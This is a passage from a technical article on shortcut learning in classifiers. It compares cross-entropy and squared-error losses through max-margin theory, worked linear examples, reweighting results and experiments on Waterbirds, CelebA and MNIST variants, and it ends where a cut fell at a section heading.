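To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues began with a balanced dataset in which every image appears twice, once with a shortcut that agrees with its label and once with one that disagrees. They then duplicated the images with agreeing shortcuts until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new constraints, so both datasets have the same max-margin solution and the same set of exact fits. Any difference between the trained networks must therefore come from the path of training. The networks trained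 on the unbalanced data were more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut, both for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

### Noise as a substitute for the core feature

Puli and colleagues found a simpler setting in which cross-entropy fails, with a single core feature that is always right. Their data model is the linear task of the worked example with its noise coordinates restored. With y for the label, z for the shortcut and B for the shortcut's scale, the input is

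x = (Bz, y, δ),

where δ consists of d − 2 independent standard normal numbers that carry no information about the label. The shortcut again agrees with the label 90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time at test, so a rule that followed it would score 10%.

A linear model trained with cross-entropy on 1,000 examples, with d = 300 and B = 10, classified all the training examples correctly. Its loss fell to about 10⁻⁹, so training was not stuck. Its test accuracy stayed below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training set. It was right on about 90% of new majority examples but only about 30% of new minority ones. A model that depended more on the core feature than on the shortcut would score at least 50% on both. The model had fewer weights than training examples, so overparameterization cannot explain its reliance on the shortcut.

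What the model used instead of the core feature was noise. Multiply the noise vector of each minority training example by its label, add up the results, and use a multiple of the sum as the noise weights. In d dimensions, a noise vector has an inner product of about d with itself but only around √d, of either sign, with any other noise vector. These weights therefore raise the margin of every one of the k minority examples in proportion to d, while they shift the majority's margins by only about √(kd). If d is much larger than k, the model can classify the majority by the shortcut and recognize each minority example by its noise. The squared norm of such a solution is about

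1/B² + 4k/d,

compared with 1 for a weight of 1 on the core feature alone. A strong shortcut, a small minority and many noise coordinates all make it cheaper.

Their Theorem 1 turns this into a general statement about the max-margin solution. There are constants C₁, C₂ and N₀ such that, for any number of training examples n above N₀, the shortcut contributes more to the score than the core feature does, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), provided that:

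- the minority is small: k < n/10,
- the dimension is large compared with the minority: d ≥ C₁ k log(3n),
- the shortcut is strong: B > C₂√(d/k).

The proof shows that the best solution in which the core feature contributes less than the shortcut has a smaller norm than the best solution in which it contributes at least as much. Under this solution, the core feature and the shortcut together contribute a negative amount on a new minority example, and the noise is equally likely to contribute a positive or a negative amount. Accuracy on the minority is therefore at most 50%.

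A corollary extends the result to models with fewer dimensions than examples. The constants are a serious limitation, because the values in the proof put C₁ above five million. With 1,000 training examples, even a single minority example would require more than 40 million dimensions. The corollary would need more than 100 million examples. The theorem shows that the mechanism exists, but the evidence for it at ordinary sizes comes from the simulation. With about 100 minority examples and 300 dimensions, 4k/d is 1.3, so the solution constructed in the proof would have a larger weight norm than using the core feature alone. The trained model must have found a mixture with a smaller norm.

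Such a mixture exists, and the max-margin solution therefore uses the shortcut, exactly when shortcut and noise together can separate the training data. This follows from the definition of the max-margin solution. A core weight of 1 gives every example a margin of exactly 1. If some combination of shortcut and noise gives every training example a positive margin by itself, adding a small amount of it, of size ε, allows the core weight to fall in proportion to ε. The smaller core weight lowers the norm in proportion to ε, while the added weights raise it only in proportion to ε², so the total falls. If no such combination exists, any cut in the core weight leaves some example with a margin below 1. Without noise, the shortcut cannot separate the data if there is at least one minority example, which is why the four-point data cause no failure in the limit.

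The condition determines only whether the model uses the shortcut at all, and a model can use a shortcut too little to affect its accuracy. Puli and colleagues make this point about the theorem of Nagarajan and colleagues, giving an example in which the shortcut has a nonzero weight but accuracy on the minority is still 100%.

Other work supports the role of noise. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) uses a similar data model and reaches the same conclusion. Training first picks up the shortcut and then moves to the core feature, unless examples have their own specific features, which let the model memorize the minority instead. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports something comparable in neural networks, where a small set of neurons strongly affects accuracy on minority training examples but has little influence on the majority. That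 would explain how the Waterbirds network could fit its minority photographs and still fail on new ones.

Puli and colleagues repeated their simulation with a network of 200 hidden units, using 3,000 examples and 100 dimensions. Its training loss fell below 10⁻¹⁰, but its test accuracy stayed below 40%. Weight decay helped little in the linear model. With 800 dimensions, the best penalty raised test accuracy to about 50%, and stronger penalties made it worse. A strong penalty limits the total norm of the weights, which favors a feature with scale 10 over one with scale 1 because the same weight produces a larger output.

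### Equal margins rule the shortcut out

Theorem 2 in the same paper shows that, for data from this model with d < n, the only weights that give every training example the same margin b > 0 are (0, b, 0, …, 0), with probability 1. A classifier with these weights depends only on the core feature.

The proof is short. Write w_z for the weight on z (with the scale B absorbed), w_y for the weight on the core feature and w_δ for the weights on the noise. After multiplying by the label, equal margins require

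w_δ·(yᵢδᵢ) = b − w_y − w_z yᵢzᵢ

for every example i. The right-hand side takes only two values, one for the majority and one for the minority. If either is nonzero, a group of d − 2 examples already determines all the noise weights. Each further example has fresh random noise, and the chance that it satisfies its own equation is zero. So both values must be zero, which is possible only if w_z = 0 and w_y = b, and the noise weights then have to be zero as well. The argument needs at least one example from each group.

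Puli and colleagues prove this for classifiers with equal margins, not for squared error, but the result for squared error follows directly. With targets of ±1, weights of (0, 1, 0, …, 0) reduce squared error to zero on every example. Any other minimum would also need zero loss, and so a margin of 1 on every example, but by Theorem 2, no other weights do this. Ordinary least squares on the ±1 labels therefore ignores the shortcut in the task where cross-entropy scored below 40%.

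This guarantee holds for any B and any shortcut that is sometimes wrong, so it is much stronger than any known for cross-entropy here. But it depends heavily on the assumptions. If the core feature is noisy, no weights fit the labels exactly in this way, and using the shortcut can reduce the squared error. With more dimensions than examples, many sets of weights give equal margins, and in high enough dimension both losses can lead to the same weights.

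Puli and colleagues tested the idea of equal margins with four modified versions of cross-entropy, called margin control losses, that discourage large margins. One of them is spectral decoupling. On the linear task, these losses reached 100% test accuracy within 5,000 passes through the data, while cross-entropy was still below 50% after 100,000. Like squared error, all four tend to push margins towards a set value, but none is plain squared error.

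### Three examples by hand

A case with three training examples shows both solutions at once. Multiply each input by its label, so that a correct prediction is always positive, and list the shortcut, the core feature and one noise coordinate:

- (10, 1, 1), from the majority,
- (10, 1, −1), from the majority,
- (−10, 1, 10), from the minority.

The core feature always predicts the label correctly. The minority example has an unusually large noise value, which represents the many noise coordinates of the full model.

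In the max-margin solution, the second and third examples are the support vectors, each with a margin of exactly 1, and the first example has a margin of 1.42. The smallest weights that give the support vectors a margin of 1 are about (0.115, 0.060, 0.209). The shortcut contributes 1.15 to the score of a majority example, and the core feature contributes only 0.06. On the minority example, the shortcut contributes −1.15, but the noise outweighs it by contributing 2.09.

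Minimizing squared error requires a margin of 1 on all three examples. This gives three independent equations in three unknowns, whose only solution is (0, 1, 0).

Take a new example with the shortcut reversed and no noise, (−10, 1, 0). The max-margin model gives it a score of −1.15 + 0.06 = −1.09 and misclassifies it. It would classify such an example correctly only if the noise value were above 5.2. The least-squares model gives the example a score of 1 and classifies it correctly. The max-margin model is still better by the usual standard, distance from the boundary to the nearest training example, which is 4.1 units for the max-margin model and only 1 unit for the least-squares model.

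The least-squares solution takes a long time to reach. The kernel matrix for these three examples has eigenvalues of about 342, 63 and 0.074, so training converges about 4,600 times more slowly in the slowest direction than in the fastest. The table includes the squared-error model after 30 steps from zero, with a step size of 0.0044 on the average loss.

| Model | Shortcut contributes | Core feature contributes | Noise weight | Score on the new example |
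|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-margin solution | 1.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 | −1.09 |
| Squared error, 30 steps | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.88 |
| Squared error, exact fit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After 30 steps, the squared-error model is almost a scaled-down copy of the max-margin solution. It classifies all three training examples correctly, and its average loss has fallen from 1 to about 0.02. It doesn't classify the new example correctly until about step 2,900. Unlike in the worked example without noise, training accuracy is 100% from the first step, so it can't show whether the model has more to learn. The guarantee for squared error applies to the exact fit, so it may not hold for a training run that stops at a small but nonzero loss.

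### Small margins in input space

In an earlier paper, *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019) tried to explain why imperceptible changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. They argued that cross-entropy places the decision boundary too close to the training examples. This seems to contradict the max-margin limit, under which the boundary should be as far from them as possible.

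The explanation is the intercept, the constant b in a linear model w·x + b. Soudry and colleagues note that their theorem covers an intercept only if it is treated as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. Training with cross-entropy then minimizes ‖w‖² + b², whereas finding the true largest margin means minimizing ‖w‖² alone. A large intercept therefore increases the sum that cross-entropy minimizes. If all the training examples share the same nonzero value in some other direction, the model can reduce this sum by using that direction as a second intercept, which tilts the boundary.

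For example, if one class is a single point at (11, 1) and the other is a single point at (9, 1), the best boundary is the vertical line x = 10, at a distance of 1 from both points. The cross-entropy limit is w = (1, −5) with b = −5, which gives margins of exactly 1 but puts the boundary only 0.2 from each point. Nar and colleagues prove a general upper bound on this distance, which gets tighter as the examples share more directions. They also show that the bound is relevant to networks, since in one trained on CIFAR-10 with momentum, a common addition to gradient descent, the features in the second-to-last layer varied in only two directions.

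Their remedy, differential training, works on pairs of examples from opposite classes. For networks, it minimizes (f(x) − f(x′) − 1)², the squared error of the difference between the two scores. On photographs of planes and horses, it reached 94.65% test accuracy, compared with 93.65% for cross-entropy, and an attacker had to change the images far more to cause an error. Squared error may be partly responsible, because a version with a logarithmic loss on the same pairs did not produce large margins in input space. But differential training differs from ordinary cross-entropy training in both the loss and the use of pairs, and the comparison measured sensitivity to small perturbations, not reliance on a shortcut.

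Nar and colleagues write that poor margins are not unique to cross-entropy and that other well-known losses will probably have the same problem. Squared error does have it in the two-point example. Both margins in the cross-entropy limit are exactly 1, so those weights also fit the targets ±1 exactly, and they are the smallest weights that do. Gradient descent on squared error, starting from zero, therefore ends at the same tilted boundary.

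## Theory of the cases where squared error relies on the shortcut too

In the linear task of Puli and colleagues, a model trained with squared error is guaranteed to ignore the shortcut only when there are more training examples than input dimensions and the core feature has no noise. If either condition fails, it can rely on the shortcut about as much as a model trained with cross-entropy, and sometimes more.

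### More dimensions than examples

Suppose there are only two training examples. As before, multiply each input by its label and list the shortcut, the core feature and one noise coordinate:

- (10, 1, 0), from the majority,
- (−10, 1, 10), from the minority.

The model has three weights and only two targets to fit, so many sets of weights fit exactly. The weights (0, 1, 0) use the core feature alone and have a squared norm of 1. The minimum-norm interpolation is about (0.095, 0.048, 0.190), with a squared norm of 0.048. With these weights, the shortcut contributes 0.95 to the score of the majority example and the core feature contributes 0.05. On the minority example, noise contributes 1.90 and outweighs the shortcut. A new example with the shortcut reversed and no noise, (−10, 1, 0), gets a score of −0.90, so the model misclassifies it.

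Cross-entropy leads to the same weights, up to scale. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu, 2020) gives a simple way to check this. The minimum-norm interpolation is always a weighted sum of the label-multiplied training examples. If no coefficient is negative, it is also the max-margin solution. Here the coefficients are 0.029 and 0.019. In the three-example case, where the two losses gave different solutions, they are −2.25, 2.75 and 0.5. The negative coefficient belongs to the majority example that had a margin of 1.42 in the max-margin solution. Unlike cross-entropy, squared error has to bring that margin down to 1.

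Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, proved that the two solutions coincide whenever the dimension is high enough. Every training example is then a support vector, with a margin of exactly 1. Their Theorem 11 covers linear models with Gaussian features. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the variances of the features along their principal directions, and n the number of training examples. The solutions coincide with probability at least 1 − 2/n if

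Σλⱼ ≥ 72 [ n√(ln n) · √(Σλⱼ²) + n√n · ln n · max λⱼ + 1 ].

The general condition requires the total variance to be very large compared with the number of examples, and not too concentrated in a few directions. If all directions have the same variance, a weaker condition is enough: d > 10n ln n + n − 1. For 1,000 examples, this means about 70,000 dimensions, whereas the general condition would require about 36 billion.

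*New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs* (Kaushik, McRae and colleagues, 2023) restates an equivalent test that shows why dimension matters. The test leaves out one training example, finds the minimum-norm interpolation of the others, and computes its margin on the omitted example. The two solutions coincide exactly when this margin is below 1 for every example. In high dimension the examples are nearly orthogonal, so fitting the others has little effect on the prediction for the omitted one. With n examples and d independent standard normal features, the margin is roughly normal with mean zero and variance n/d. The largest of the n margins is about √(2 ln n · n/d), which is below 1 if d exceeds 2n ln n.

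Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, proved that for Gaussian features of equal variance, the two methods start to coincide at a sharp threshold of 2n ln n dimensions, where n is the number of examples. They found the same threshold in simulations with other distributions. They also proved that, for a broad class of independent features, the methods are very unlikely to coincide when the dimension is only proportional to n.

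### The linear task with 100,000 noise coordinates

The same thing happens in the task of Puli and colleagues once it has enough noise coordinates. Take 900 majority and 100 minority examples, a shortcut of scale 10, and D noise coordinates. Let S be the shortcut's contribution to the score of a majority example and C the core feature's. To reach a margin of 1, noise must supply 1 − S − C on each majority example and 1 + S − C on each minority example. When D is large, the noise vectors are nearly orthogonal and have a squared length of about D, so supplying an amount r on one example adds r²/D to the squared norm. The total is approximately

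S²/100 + C² + [900(1 − S − C)² + 100(1 + S − C)²]/D.

With D = 100,000, the minimum is at S ≈ 0.40 and C ≈ 0.007. The noise contributes a positive amount on every training example, so the coefficients are also positive and the max-margin solution is the same. On a new minority example, the shortcut and core feature together contribute about −0.39, while the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.07. The model therefore gets almost every new minority example wrong, and it gets almost every new majority example right. If the shortcut agrees with the label only 10% of the time at test, accuracy is about 10% under both losses. With 298 noise coordinates and the same 1,000 examples, least squares would score 100%.

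With this many noise coordinates, memorizing examples by their noise lowers the norm under squared error, as it does under cross-entropy. Squared error's exact targets prevent this only when there are too few noise coordinates to fit every target.

### How close real networks come

The proofs concern linear models, so applying them to a network requires choosing which features to count. The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds has 2,048 features in its last hidden layer. With 4,795 training photographs, the 2n ln n threshold is about 81,000 features, far more than that layer has. Retraining only the last layer would therefore fall in the setting where the two losses can differ.

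If the whole network behaves like its linear approximation, each of its more than 20 million parameters counts as a feature, but this number alone does not guarantee that the solutions coincide. Hsu and colleagues showed that, for independent features, they coincide if the total variance divided by the largest single variance exceeds a constant times n log n. A network whose gradients vary mostly along a few directions can fail this condition however many parameters it has. A strong shortcut is itself a direction with large variance, so it makes the condition harder to meet, although the linear task shows that the solutions can coincide even when the condition is not met.

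Kaushik and colleagues extended the theory to kernel methods, which include very wide networks. Earlier proofs required independent or nearly independent features, but a kernel's features are all functions of the same input. Their theorem allows strongly dependent features, such as sines and cosines of a single number, but it assumes that the label probabilities depend only on the leading features. In one case with n examples and n^β features, n^r of which have large variances, they prove the coincidence when β > 3, r < 2/3 and the remaining features are not too weak. With 1,000 examples, β > 3 means more than a billion features.

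These conditions are sufficient but often not necessary. In a simulation by Muthukumar and colleagues with 529 examples and 12,167 features, every example became a support vector for some choices of the variances, although their theorem would have required more than 280,000 features to guarantee this. The solutions can also be similar when there are too few features for them to coincide. Hsu and colleagues quote an older estimate that, when features have equal variance, about 3% of examples are not support vectors with five times as many features as examples, and about 0.2% with ten times as many.

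It is unclear whether trained image networks meet any of these conditions. The coefficient test requires only the neural tangent kernel on the training set, so one could run it on a particular network, at least while the linear approximation holds.

### Reweighting the minority

A common remedy for shortcut learning is to give minority examples a larger weight in the loss. Importance weighting uses fixed weights, for example so that all four groups of Waterbirds count equally. Group DRO (Sagawa et al.) shifts weight during training towards the groups with the highest loss. But if a linear model fits its training data exactly and trains for long enough, neither method changes the final classifier, whichever loss the model uses.

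*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves this for both losses in linear models with linearly independent training inputs. Under squared error, each gradient step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the model's weights, however much importance each example is given. If the weights start at zero, they therefore remain a combination of these inputs. Only one such combination fits all the targets, so every reweighting that brings the training error to zero reaches the same weights. The proof that the error reaches zero assumes small steps and importance weights that settle at positive values. When Zhai and colleagues trained a linear model on five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, plain training, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same weights.

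Under cross-entropy, all of these methods converge to the max-margin direction. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains that giving an example a weight of 10 is the same as including ten copies of it, which adds no new constraints to the max-margin problem. At a large margin m, this weight changes the example's loss from about exp(−m) to about exp(−(m − 2.3)). The example behaves as if its margin were 2.3 smaller, which matters less as all the margins grow.

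The results for wide networks differ more between the losses. For squared error, Zhai and colleagues proved that reweighted and plain training give nearly the same outputs on any new input, and that the gap shrinks to zero as the width grows. There is no such theorem for cross-entropy without weight decay, because the parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation of the network no longer holds.

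If a reweighted squared-error network is trained with weight decay and its training loss falls below ε, its outputs differ by at most about √ε from those of a network trained without reweighting or weight decay. Under the same conditions, a reweighted cross-entropy network agrees in sign with the max-margin classifier wherever that classifier's score exceeds about 1/√(ln(1/2ε)). For ε = 0.0001, the two bounds are 0.01 and 0.34, before constants that the theorems leave unspecified. Weak weight decay therefore doesn't make reweighting effective under squared error, while the guarantee for cross-entropy allows reweighting to have a larger effect.

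Reweighting can still help if training stops early. In the worked example without noise coordinates, balancing the two groups removes the correlation between shortcut and label, so the shortcut's weight stays at zero throughout training. Training on squared error without reweighting reaches the same end point, but the model first learns the shortcut and then unlearns it.

### Changing the tail or the targets

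Wang and colleagues attribute the failure of importance weights to the exponential tail of cross-entropy. They propose losses that fall like 1/m^α at large margins m instead. For a linear model, gradient descent then converges to the direction θ that minimizes

Σᵢ wᵢ / (yᵢ θ·xᵢ)^α

among unit vectors that classify every example correctly, where wᵢ is the importance weight of example i. This direction depends on the weights.

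They prove the advantage in a setting with two unequally common classes, not with a shortcut. If the majority class has τ times as many examples as the minority and α = 1, a minority weight of about τ³ brings the error on balanced test data towards zero in high dimension. The max-margin classifier keeps an error of at least 1/8 when the imbalance is severe. Although a weight of τ would balance the classes, the cube makes sense for nearly orthogonal examples, because the squared norm of the classifier's weights is then proportional to the sum of the squared margins. Minimizing Σ wᵢ/mᵢ with that sum held fixed gives margins proportional to the cube root of wᵢ. A weight of τ³ thus gives minority examples τ times the margin, which compensates for their being τ times rarer.

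Wang and colleagues tested the idea in neural networks on CelebA, using only 2% of the training images, which left 33 in the smallest group. They kept training well after the networks reached 100% training accuracy. Reweighting had little effect with cross-entropy but improved test accuracy with the new loss. Across their experiments, the new loss outperformed reweighted cross-entropy by up to 9%.

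Squared error has no such tail to change. Its importance weights stop mattering because a solution that brings a convex loss to zero on every example also minimizes every reweighted version of that loss, according to an older result that Wang and colleagues cite.

Under squared error, the targets can be changed. *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (2022) analyzes a modified cross-entropy loss that multiplies each group's logits by its own factor Δ. In high enough dimension, every example again becomes a support vector, and training converges to the direction that fits the targets y/Δ exactly. A small Δ for the minority therefore has the same effect as squared error with a larger minority target.

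In the two-example case, raising the minority's target from 1 to 10 lowers the shortcut's contribution from 0.95 to 0.78 and raises the core feature's from 0.05 to 0.22. The model correctly classifies the new example, whose shortcut is reversed, once the target exceeds about 25. Like ordinary reweighting, choosing such targets requires knowing which examples are in the minority.

### Variation within the groups

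Squared error can favour the shortcut for reasons other than too many dimensions. Lim and colleagues show that this can happen even with unlimited training data, where memorizing individual examples is impossible.

In this theory, the training data is a mixture of Gaussian clusters. Cluster k makes up a share πₖ of the data and has mean μₖ and variance σₖ² in every direction. Each combination of label and shortcut value forms one or more clusters, and the majority clusters have much larger shares than the minority clusters. The model is a linear network, whose neural tangent kernel is proportional to the inner product of two inputs.

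The average of xxᵀ over such data is σ̄²I + Σπₖμₖμₖᵀ, where σ̄² = Σπₖσₖ² is the average variance. Proposition 3.1 of Lim and colleagues follows from this. The kernel's eigenfunctions are inner products with unit vectors v, and their eigenvalues are

λ = σ̄² + a,

where a is the eigenvalue of Σπₖμₖμₖᵀ along v. Directions close to the mean of a large cluster have a large a, so the network learns them quickly. The proposition also covers the case where a waterbird on land looks much like a landbird on land. The direction that separates two such clusters has a small a, and the network learns it slowly.

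Proposition 3.2 describes the end of training. The linear model that minimizes squared error gives direction vₖ the weight

wₖ = [Σ₊ πⱼ μⱼ·vₖ − Σ₋ πⱼ μⱼ·vₖ] / (σ̄² + aₖ),

where the two sums run over the clusters with label +1 and −1. If the cluster means are orthogonal to each other, each cluster has its own direction, and the size of its weight is

πₖ‖μₖ‖ / (σ̄² + πₖ‖μₖ‖²).

Without variance, πₖ cancels and the size of a cluster makes no difference. With variance, larger clusters get larger weights.

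In one example, the data form four clusters with orthogonal means of length 1. Each label has a majority cluster with a 0.45 share of the data and a minority cluster with a 0.05 share. With variance 1, the least-squares weights are 0.45/1.45 = 0.310 for the majority clusters and 0.05/1.05 = 0.048 for the minority clusters, a ratio of 6.5. With variance 0.01, they are 0.978 and 0.833, a ratio of 1.2. A classifier that ignored the shortcut would give all four clusters weights of the same size. The table compares this classifier's accuracy with that of the least-squares solution.

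| Variance | Majority weight | Minority weight | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Accuracy with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.310 | 0.048 | 76% | 54% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 0.818 | 0.333 | 98% | 80% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 0.978 | 0.833 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The effect on accuracy is largest at intermediate variance. At variance 0.01, the clusters are so far apart that the uneven weights cause almost no errors. At variance 1, the clusters overlap heavily, which violates the proposition's assumption that the labels nearly separate them, although the formula still holds if each example takes the label of its cluster. At variance 0.1, least squares is 14 percentage points less accurate on the minority than equal weights are. But its average accuracy on data like the training set is higher, 96% compared with 94%, because the majority makes up 90% of the data.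 Since the shortcut is useful on such data, any loss that rewards average performance gives some reason to use it.

Raising the variance brings the learning speeds closer together but moves the final weights further apart. At variance 0.01, the eigenvalues are 0.46 and 0.06, so the network learns the majority directions almost eight times as fast, but it ends with nearly equal weights. At variance 1, the eigenvalues are 1.45 and 1.05, so the speeds are similar, but the final weights are very different. A strong early preference for the shortcut therefore doesn't imply a strong preference at the end.

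The variance in the denominator has the same effect as weight decay, since adding a penalty on the squared weights would increase σ̄². Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, studied such a penalty for least squares on data with a core feature and a correlated feature that does not itself predict the label. They prove that the penalty with the lowest test loss on data like the training set lies in a range where a stronger penalty would increase reliance on the shortcut. Tuning weight decay for ordinary test performance therefore leads to more shortcut reliance than a slightly weaker penalty would.

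Lim and colleagues' weight formula involves neither cross-entropy nor growing margins, so the max-margin bias cannot be the only cause of shortcut learning. But the formula does not show whether a network relies on the shortcut more when trained with squared error or with cross-entropy.

### When the core feature is noisy

This result is consistent with the theorem of Puli and colleagues that equal margins rule out the shortcut. Their theorem assumes that the core feature equals the label exactly, so a weight on that feature alone can give every example the same margin. In the clusters of Lim and colleagues, the examples vary in every direction, including the core direction, so no linear model can give them all equal margins. The linear model with the lowest squared error uses the shortcut.

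Adding noise to the core feature turns one case into the other. Take the shortcut 10z, which agrees with the label 90% of the time, and replace the core feature y by y + ε, where ε is normal with variance s². With unlimited data and no other coordinates, the least-squares solution contributes

- 80s²/(36 + 100s²) from the shortcut, on majority examples,
- 36/(36 + 100s²) from the core feature, on average.

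At s² = 0 these are 0 and 1, as the theorem requires. As s² increases, the shortcut's share grows steadily and overtakes the core feature's at s² = 0.45. The shortcut's scale of 10 affects only how fast the model learns, not these contributions.

Cross-entropy also has an exact solution here. The ideal logit, which a linear model can represent, is log 9 (about 2.20) times the shortcut's sign plus 2/s² times the noisy core feature.

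| Core noise variance s² | Shortcut relative to core, squared error | Shortcut relative to core, cross-entropy | Minority accuracy, squared error | Minority accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy of core feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 50% | 77% | 93% |
| 1 | 2.22 | 1.10 | 11% | 46% | 84% |

Both losses use the shortcut, but squared error relies on it about twice as much. The likely reason is that squared error penalizes margins well above 1, which helped it before, while cross-entropy does not. A noisy core feature produces some of these large margins, so squared error keeps that feature's weight lower. This difference depends on the model being linear, because a model flexible enough to represent the ideal output for squared error would classify every example as the cross-entropy solution does. It also depends on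 having plenty of data, because with few examples and many noise coordinates, cross-entropy has the problems of the max-margin solution.

With two binary features, a classifier switches from following the core feature to following the shortcut at the same point under both losses. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) studies a core feature and a shortcut that each equal the label or its opposite. Let γ and ρ be their respective correlations with the label in training. For cross-entropy with weight decay, Li proves that if the core feature is perfect (γ = 1), the classifier gives the shortcut some weight but less than the core feature, so it makes no errors. If the core feature is noisy, the classifier follows the shortcut whenever ρ > γ.

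The same calculation for squared error with weight decay of strength μ gives

(shortcut weight) − (core weight) = (ρ − γ)/(1 + μ − γρ),

which is positive under exactly the same condition. In Li's main example, γ = 0.55 and ρ = 0.80, so the core feature is right 77.5% of the time in training and the shortcut 90%. A linear model trained with either loss then predicts the shortcut's value on every input.

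Following the shortcut can help or hurt accuracy, depending on the test data. Li tests the same classifier on data where the shortcut's correlation with the label is 0.70 and on data where it is −0.30. The shortcut rule is right 85% of the time in the first case, which is more often than the core feature, and 35% of the time in the second.

### A strong logit penalty turns cross-entropy into squared error

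Spectral decoupling, the remedy Pezeshki and colleagues propose, adds a penalty (c/2)f² on the logit f to the cross-entropy loss. Lim and colleagues prove (Corollary 3.3) that as c grows, the decision boundary of a linear network trained with this loss approaches the one it would learn with squared error.

The derivation is short. A large c keeps the logits small, and for small f

log(1 + exp(−yf)) ≈ log 2 − yf/2 + f²/8.

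Adding the penalty and completing the square gives

((4c + 1)/8) · (f − 2y/(4c + 1))² + constant.

This is squared error with the target 2y/(4c + 1) instead of y. In a linear model, shrinking all the targets by the same factor shrinks all the weights by that factor, which leaves the decision boundary unchanged.

The approximation is already good at c = 1, where the formula gives a target of 0.400 and the logit that minimizes the penalized loss on a single example is 0.401. At c = 0.1 the two values are 1.43 and 1.63, so the penalized loss is less like squared error. Lim and colleagues saw the same trend in a small nonlinear network, where the boundary at c = 1 matched the one from squared error.

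Adding the penalty to squared error does not change a linear model's boundary for any c. The sum ½(f − y)² + (c/2)f² equals ((1 + c)/2) · (f − y/(1 + c))² plus a constant, so the penalty again only shrinks the targets. Penalizing the logits more strongly therefore cannot stop a linear model trained with squared error from relying on the shortcut in the clustered data.

If the model can fit the training data exactly, the link between spectral decoupling and squared error holds at any positive c. The penalized loss is smallest at the same margin for every example, and a linear model trained from zero reaches the smallest weights that give every example this margin. These weights are a multiple of the minimum-norm interpolation. In the linear task with fewer dimensions than examples, these weights use only the core feature. In the two-example case, they are a multiple of (0.095, 0.048, 0.190),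 so spectral decoupling relies on the shortcut as much as either loss does without the penalty.

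## Experiments that swap one loss for the other

Very few experiments train the same network on the same shortcut data with both losses. In the most direct one, Lim and colleagues tested whether shortcut learning depends on the max-margin bias that Puli and colleagues blame for it. They trained each network with cross-entropy, squared error and spectral decoupling. If the max-margin bias were the main cause, squared error and spectral decoupling should considerably reduce reliance on the shortcut.

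### One design, three losses

Two of the datasets, Colored MNIST and Patched MNIST, contain handwritten digits. Colored MNIST here is the version without label noise. Patched MNIST replaces the colour with a 3 × 3 patch in the corner of the image. The patch appears on 95% of the digits from 0 to 4 and on 5% of the digits from 5 to 9. Lim and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 256 hidden units on each of these datasets. For Waterbirds and CelebA, they used ResNet-18, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

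The training settings were the same for every loss: stochastic gradient descent (small steps on random batches of examples), a learning rate of 0.001 and weak weight decay. The spectral decoupling penalty had a coefficient of 0.1. Training lasted 130 passes through the data for CelebA and 200 for the other datasets.

Test accuracy was nearly the same under all three losses. On Colored MNIST it was about 0.92, compared with over 0.98 for a network trained on ordinary MNIST. On Waterbirds it was about 0.82 and on CelebA about 0.951.

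The Colored MNIST result indicates only mild reliance on colour. Half of the test digits have the misleading colour, so a network that followed colour alone would score 50%. Average accuracy was 92%, so accuracy on the misleading half was at least 84%. Lim and colleagues plausibly attribute the shortfall from 98% to the shortcut, but digits with randomly assigned colours would have been a better control than ordinary MNIST.

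The experiments on photographs compared the network's predictions with both the true labels and "shortcut labels". Every image in a group gets the same shortcut label, which is the class a trained network predicted for most of that group's test images. On Waterbirds, the shortcut label is "waterbird" only for waterbirds on water, and on CelebA it is "blond" only for blond women. Under every loss, predictions matched the shortcut labels slightly more often than the true ones, at about 0.83 against 0.82 on Waterbirds and 0.953 against 0.951 on CelebA.

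Some of this is circular, because the shortcut labels come from a network's mistakes. But the labels also fit the predictions of networks trained with the other losses, which the way they were made does not guarantee.

### What the averages imply for the worst group

Lim and colleagues do not report worst-group accuracy for each loss. They give one set of predictions by group, without saying which loss they used to train the network. It correctly classified 99.4% of landbirds on land, 92.7% of waterbirds on water, 76.0% of landbirds on water and 47.2% of waterbirds on land. On CelebA, it classified 40.4% of blond men as blond.

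The averages do allow a rough estimate for every loss. On Waterbirds, the shortcut labels and the true labels differ only for waterbirds on land. If the network gets a fraction a of that group right, its match with the shortcut labels exceeds its true accuracy by

(group's share of the test set) × (1 − 2a).

Landbirds make up 78% of the data, and half of the waterbirds in the test set are on land, so waterbirds on land make up about 11% of the test set. A gap of 0.01 then gives a ≈ 45%, though because the two averages are rounded, a could be anywhere from 41% to 50%. If blond men are as rare in the test set as in training, the same calculation for them gives about 38%, with a range of 32% to 44%.

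If the published averages are accurate to the last digit, squared error left the network wrong on at least half of the waterbirds on land. An improvement of 20 percentage points over cross-entropy is impossible in this setup, but a difference of several points is possible, because a nine-point change in this group moves the average by only one point.

In *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023), a conventionally trained network's mean accuracy fell by 9.8 points and its worst-group accuracy by 22.6 points when the share of training images with matching bird and background rose from 95% to 99%.

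### Availability

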